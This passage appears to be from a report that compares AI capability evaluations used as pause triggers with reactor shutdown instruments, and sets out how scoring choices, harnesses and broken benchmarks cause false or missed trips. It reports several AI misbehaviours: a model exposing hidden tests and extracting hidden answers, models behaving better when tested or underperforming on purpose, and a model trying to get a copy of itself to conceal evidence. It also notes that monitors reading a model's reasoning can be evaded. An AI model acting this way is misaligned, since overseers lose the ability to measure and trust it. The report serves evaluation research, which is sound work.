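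The fault was in a calculation, as with the miscalculated turbine pressure at Browns Ferry 1. The model's answers and their marks did not change, so repeating the tests would probably have produced the same kind of error.

This counts as a false trip only if the corrected value is right. METR tried other reasonable treatments, and most of them gave even lower values.

| Treatment of the Opus 4.6 results | Time horizon | Above 13 hours? | Above 8 hours? |
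|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | about 14 h 30 min | Yes | Yes |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min | No | Yes |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h | No | Yes |
| Allowance for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min | No | No |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No | No |
| Private tasks only, with the same allowance | 5 h 20 min | No | No |

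In the third row, METR gave the model a better record than it had earned, and the model's time horizon fell. A few failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and without them it can be steeper and cross 50 per cent at a shorter task length. A trigger based on the horizon could therefore move further from activating as a model became more reliable.

The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a handful of public research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The human times are also rough, because when METR enlarged the task set in January, it had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

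METR's 95 per cent interval around the first published value ran from 6 hours to nearly 98 hours, a factor of 16. The steam-line pressure switches described earlier had an allowance of about 2 per cent. In January, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors had already warned in a METR note (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

A developer could allow for the interval by pausing only when its lower end passes the limit, which would prevent most false trips, or as soon as its upper end does, which would prevent most missed trips. With a 13-hour limit, Opus 4.6 would have kept running under the first rule and stopped under the second, so the choice of rule matters far more than the March correction did.

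### Cheating attempts as successes or failures

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

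| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

With a limit anywhere between 11.3 and 270 hours, a pause would have depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model found the answer instead of doing the work. Counting them as successes makes a false trip more likely, and counting them as failures makes a missed trip more likely, because a model that finds the answer has not shown whether it can do the work. Discarding them is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

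These options resemble tripping, holding or dropping a reactor channel that has lost its data. The right choice also depends on what the trigger is for. If the trigger concerns cyberattacks, a model that breaks into its own test environment has arguably shown part of the dangerous ability, and a failing mark would hide that.

METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* placed the lowest estimate roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR's judgment seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores, so they were not fully independent evidence. OpenAI also had the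 right to approve METR's post, though METR wrote that it changed no conclusions as a result.

### The software around the model

Most tests of AI models use a harness, the software that passes the model each question, gives it tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. The choice of harness can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

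With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
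| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A trigger at 80 per cent would have acted in all six runs with the second harness and in none with the first.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support its explanation.

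Neither harness is faulty. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and it works well for that. But using it for a trigger meant to catch dangerous ability makes a missed trip more likely, because someone misusing the model would choose the software that works best.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can produce a false trip. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. A rule that reacted to sudden jumps would have registered a rise of 92.1 points, when the like-for-like rise was 54.9. That is still a very large jump, so either figure might well have exceeded a sensible limit.

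TNW also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. Sol's score on the ExploitBench test went from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, and the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. That score is too high for a trigger that covers only what customers can use, but the lower one is too low for a trigger that covers everything the model can do.

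### Strict graders and wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to public software. A model reads the description of a fault and writes a correction, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82. One hidden test, for example, required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed.

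If nobody could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84 per cent.

The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, and progress had slowed. Someone watching for a score of 90 per cent could have waited indefinitely, however capable the models became, much as a reactor protection system can fail to trip when it should.

The same benchmark also had a fault that raised scores, because its problems and their solutions were public. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one case its reasoning included memorized details from the software's release notes. This fault makes a false trip more likely, because the score rises with exposure to the answers. The two faults partly cancel, but the size of each is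 uncontrolled, so the total could be too high for one model and too low for another.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers identified 249 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and an automated review with a final human check identified 200. Some tests were so strict that they rejected good work, and others checked so little that incomplete repairs passed.

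The scores themselves show that models were passing broken tasks. The best pass rate was 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. If 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so a model that solved every sound task must still have passed at least

587 − 482 = 105 broken ones.

Reviewers named weak tests as the most common fault in only 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of these passes must have had another explanation. The model may have guessed or known what a strict test required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

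Errors in mathematics tests have mostly lowered scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, so 42 per cent had contained errors. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors therefore made a missed trip more likely under a fixed score threshold, but would have had little effect on a rule that compared models with each other.

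It is harder to tell how large the effect was. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, puts GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier at about 35.4 per cent before the correction and 72.5 per cent after, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. Epoch's counts make that doubtful. The old tier had 48 private problems, so the first score means 17 right answers. Epoch corrected 12 problems in the tier and removed 7. Suppose the model had failed all 19 of these and then solved every corrected one. Its new score would be

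(17 + 12) / 41 ≈ 71 per cent.

The correction alone could not have raised the score above that, yet the reported score is slightly higher. It is unlikely that every corrected problem raised the model's score, so different settings or ordinary variation between runs probably account for part of the rise.

### Missing answers counted as wrong

An AI evaluation can also lose data, as a reactor channel can. In July 2025 Epoch AI ran Grok 4, a model from xAI, on FrontierMath's hardest tier through xAI's servers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that connections failed in 8 of the 48 attempts. Epoch was short of time, so it sent those attempts straight to the grader, which generally marks such cases wrong. The published score was 2 per cent, or one correct answer out of 48.

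| Treatment of the 8 failed attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 1 / 48 ≈ 2% |
| Leave out | 1 / 40 = 2.5% |
| Count as right | 9 / 48 ≈ 19% |

Grok 4 was unlikely to have solved all eight, given its results on the rest, so the published figure was probably close. But marking a missing answer as wrong is the same mistake as storing a blank flow reading as zero, and with a capability trigger it makes a missed trip more likely. The effect would be larger with a stronger model. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the problems but loses a sixth of its attempts will score about 50 per cent. Epoch handled later failures more carefully. When Google's servers failed during tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch retried each attempt at least ten times before marking it wrong.

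### Shared faults and the lack of a reference

The comparison between AI tests and reactor instruments is this report's inference from the two records, and it works better in some respects than in others. METR, OpenAI, ARC Prize and Epoch AI do not make it in their accounts of these cases.

The comparison with reactor shutdowns works best for faults that several measurements share, like the one in the sensing line at Hatch 2 in 1990. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that a fault in the grader for one FrontierMath problem had wrongly failed GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. OpenAI also wrote that ARC-AGI-3 was not the first benchmark on which a generic harness had discarded its models' reasoning. Two tests run through the same harness can agree and both be wrong, because a fault in the harness can affect both.

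The two SWE-bench sets shared no grader, but their makers built both in the same way, from public software projects whose tests were written for a different purpose. OpenAI switched from one to the other and found overly strict tests, incomplete descriptions and leaked solutions in both. A developer who required both scores to cross a limit before pausing would have gained much less protection than two independent benchmarks would have given, just as voting does little against a common-cause failure.

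Water level and pressure exist independently of the instruments that measure them, so a technician can check a transmitter by applying a known pressure. AI evaluators can't check a capability test this way because nobody can supply a model of known ability. METR's results depend on which tasks it includes and how long it thinks people would take to do them, even though it reports them in hours, a physical unit. When two capability tests disagree, there may be no third measurement that settles which is right.

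AI tests also run out of range faster than plant instruments. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Plant instruments can go off scale, but their designers know the highest pressure a vessel can reach, while AI test makers have to keep adding harder tasks as the models improve.

### Time to check a reading

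A boiling-water reactor that loses its feedwater has to scram within seconds, so nobody can check the water-level reading first. METR's AI evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should need only about a day, but the software often breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review the attempts that look like cheating. A trigger that stopped work as soon as METR finished would therefore save little time over one that allowed two more days for checking.

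Those two days would catch only some faults. A reviewer can quickly check for known problems by rerunning failed connections, recounting cheating attempts or trying a second harness, but unknown problems took much longer to find. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and announced its flaws 18 months later. FrontierMath's hardest tier was in use for more than 11 months before Epoch published the corrected version.

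A low score may seem unremarkable, so people have less reason to check it for mistakes than a surprisingly high one. OpenAI investigated Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 because they clashed with its success at other games and because OpenAI wanted them to be higher. A developer whose model has just stayed below a pause threshold has no such motive. False and missed reactor trips have the same imbalance in scrutiny.

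Correcting a faulty test can also take weeks after someone finds the fault. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the corrected set followed 32 days later. A pause trigger would need a rule for the period between finding a fault and correcting it, like the repair time limits in a nuclear plant's licence. Otherwise, a developer could ignore a threshold for as long as the test was under repair.

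### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the water in a reactor vessel, AI models sometimes behave differently because they are being measured. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and they can and do behave better in tests. In June, METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

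A model that cheats or hides its actions in ordinary use may refrain during a test of its behaviour. This makes the test more likely to miss the problem, like a protection system that fails to trip a reactor when it should. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model can't display a skill it lacks. It can deliberately do badly, however, and METR has begun to study whether capable models might do this. Cheating on a test has the opposite effect and can make the same model look more able than it is. A developer therefore can't simply correct all scores upwards or downwards.

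The remedies METR is considering include simulations realistic enough to pass for ordinary use, though it doesn't know whether they are feasible. It is also exploring detectors that inspect a model's internal activity or written reasoning for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. Those detectors would also need to be checked, because a model that stopped writing down its suspicions would look the same as one that had none.

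METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A better result from a later model could therefore mean either that it is safer or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and traditional pre-release testing cannot distinguish the two. METR thinks distinguishing them would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

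Adding more tests to an AI evaluation helps less than adding channels to a reactor. Two water-level transmitters on separate lines fail independently because the water doesn't affect how they fail. A model that recognises tests can distort the results of all of them at once, even if the tests have different graders, software and authors.
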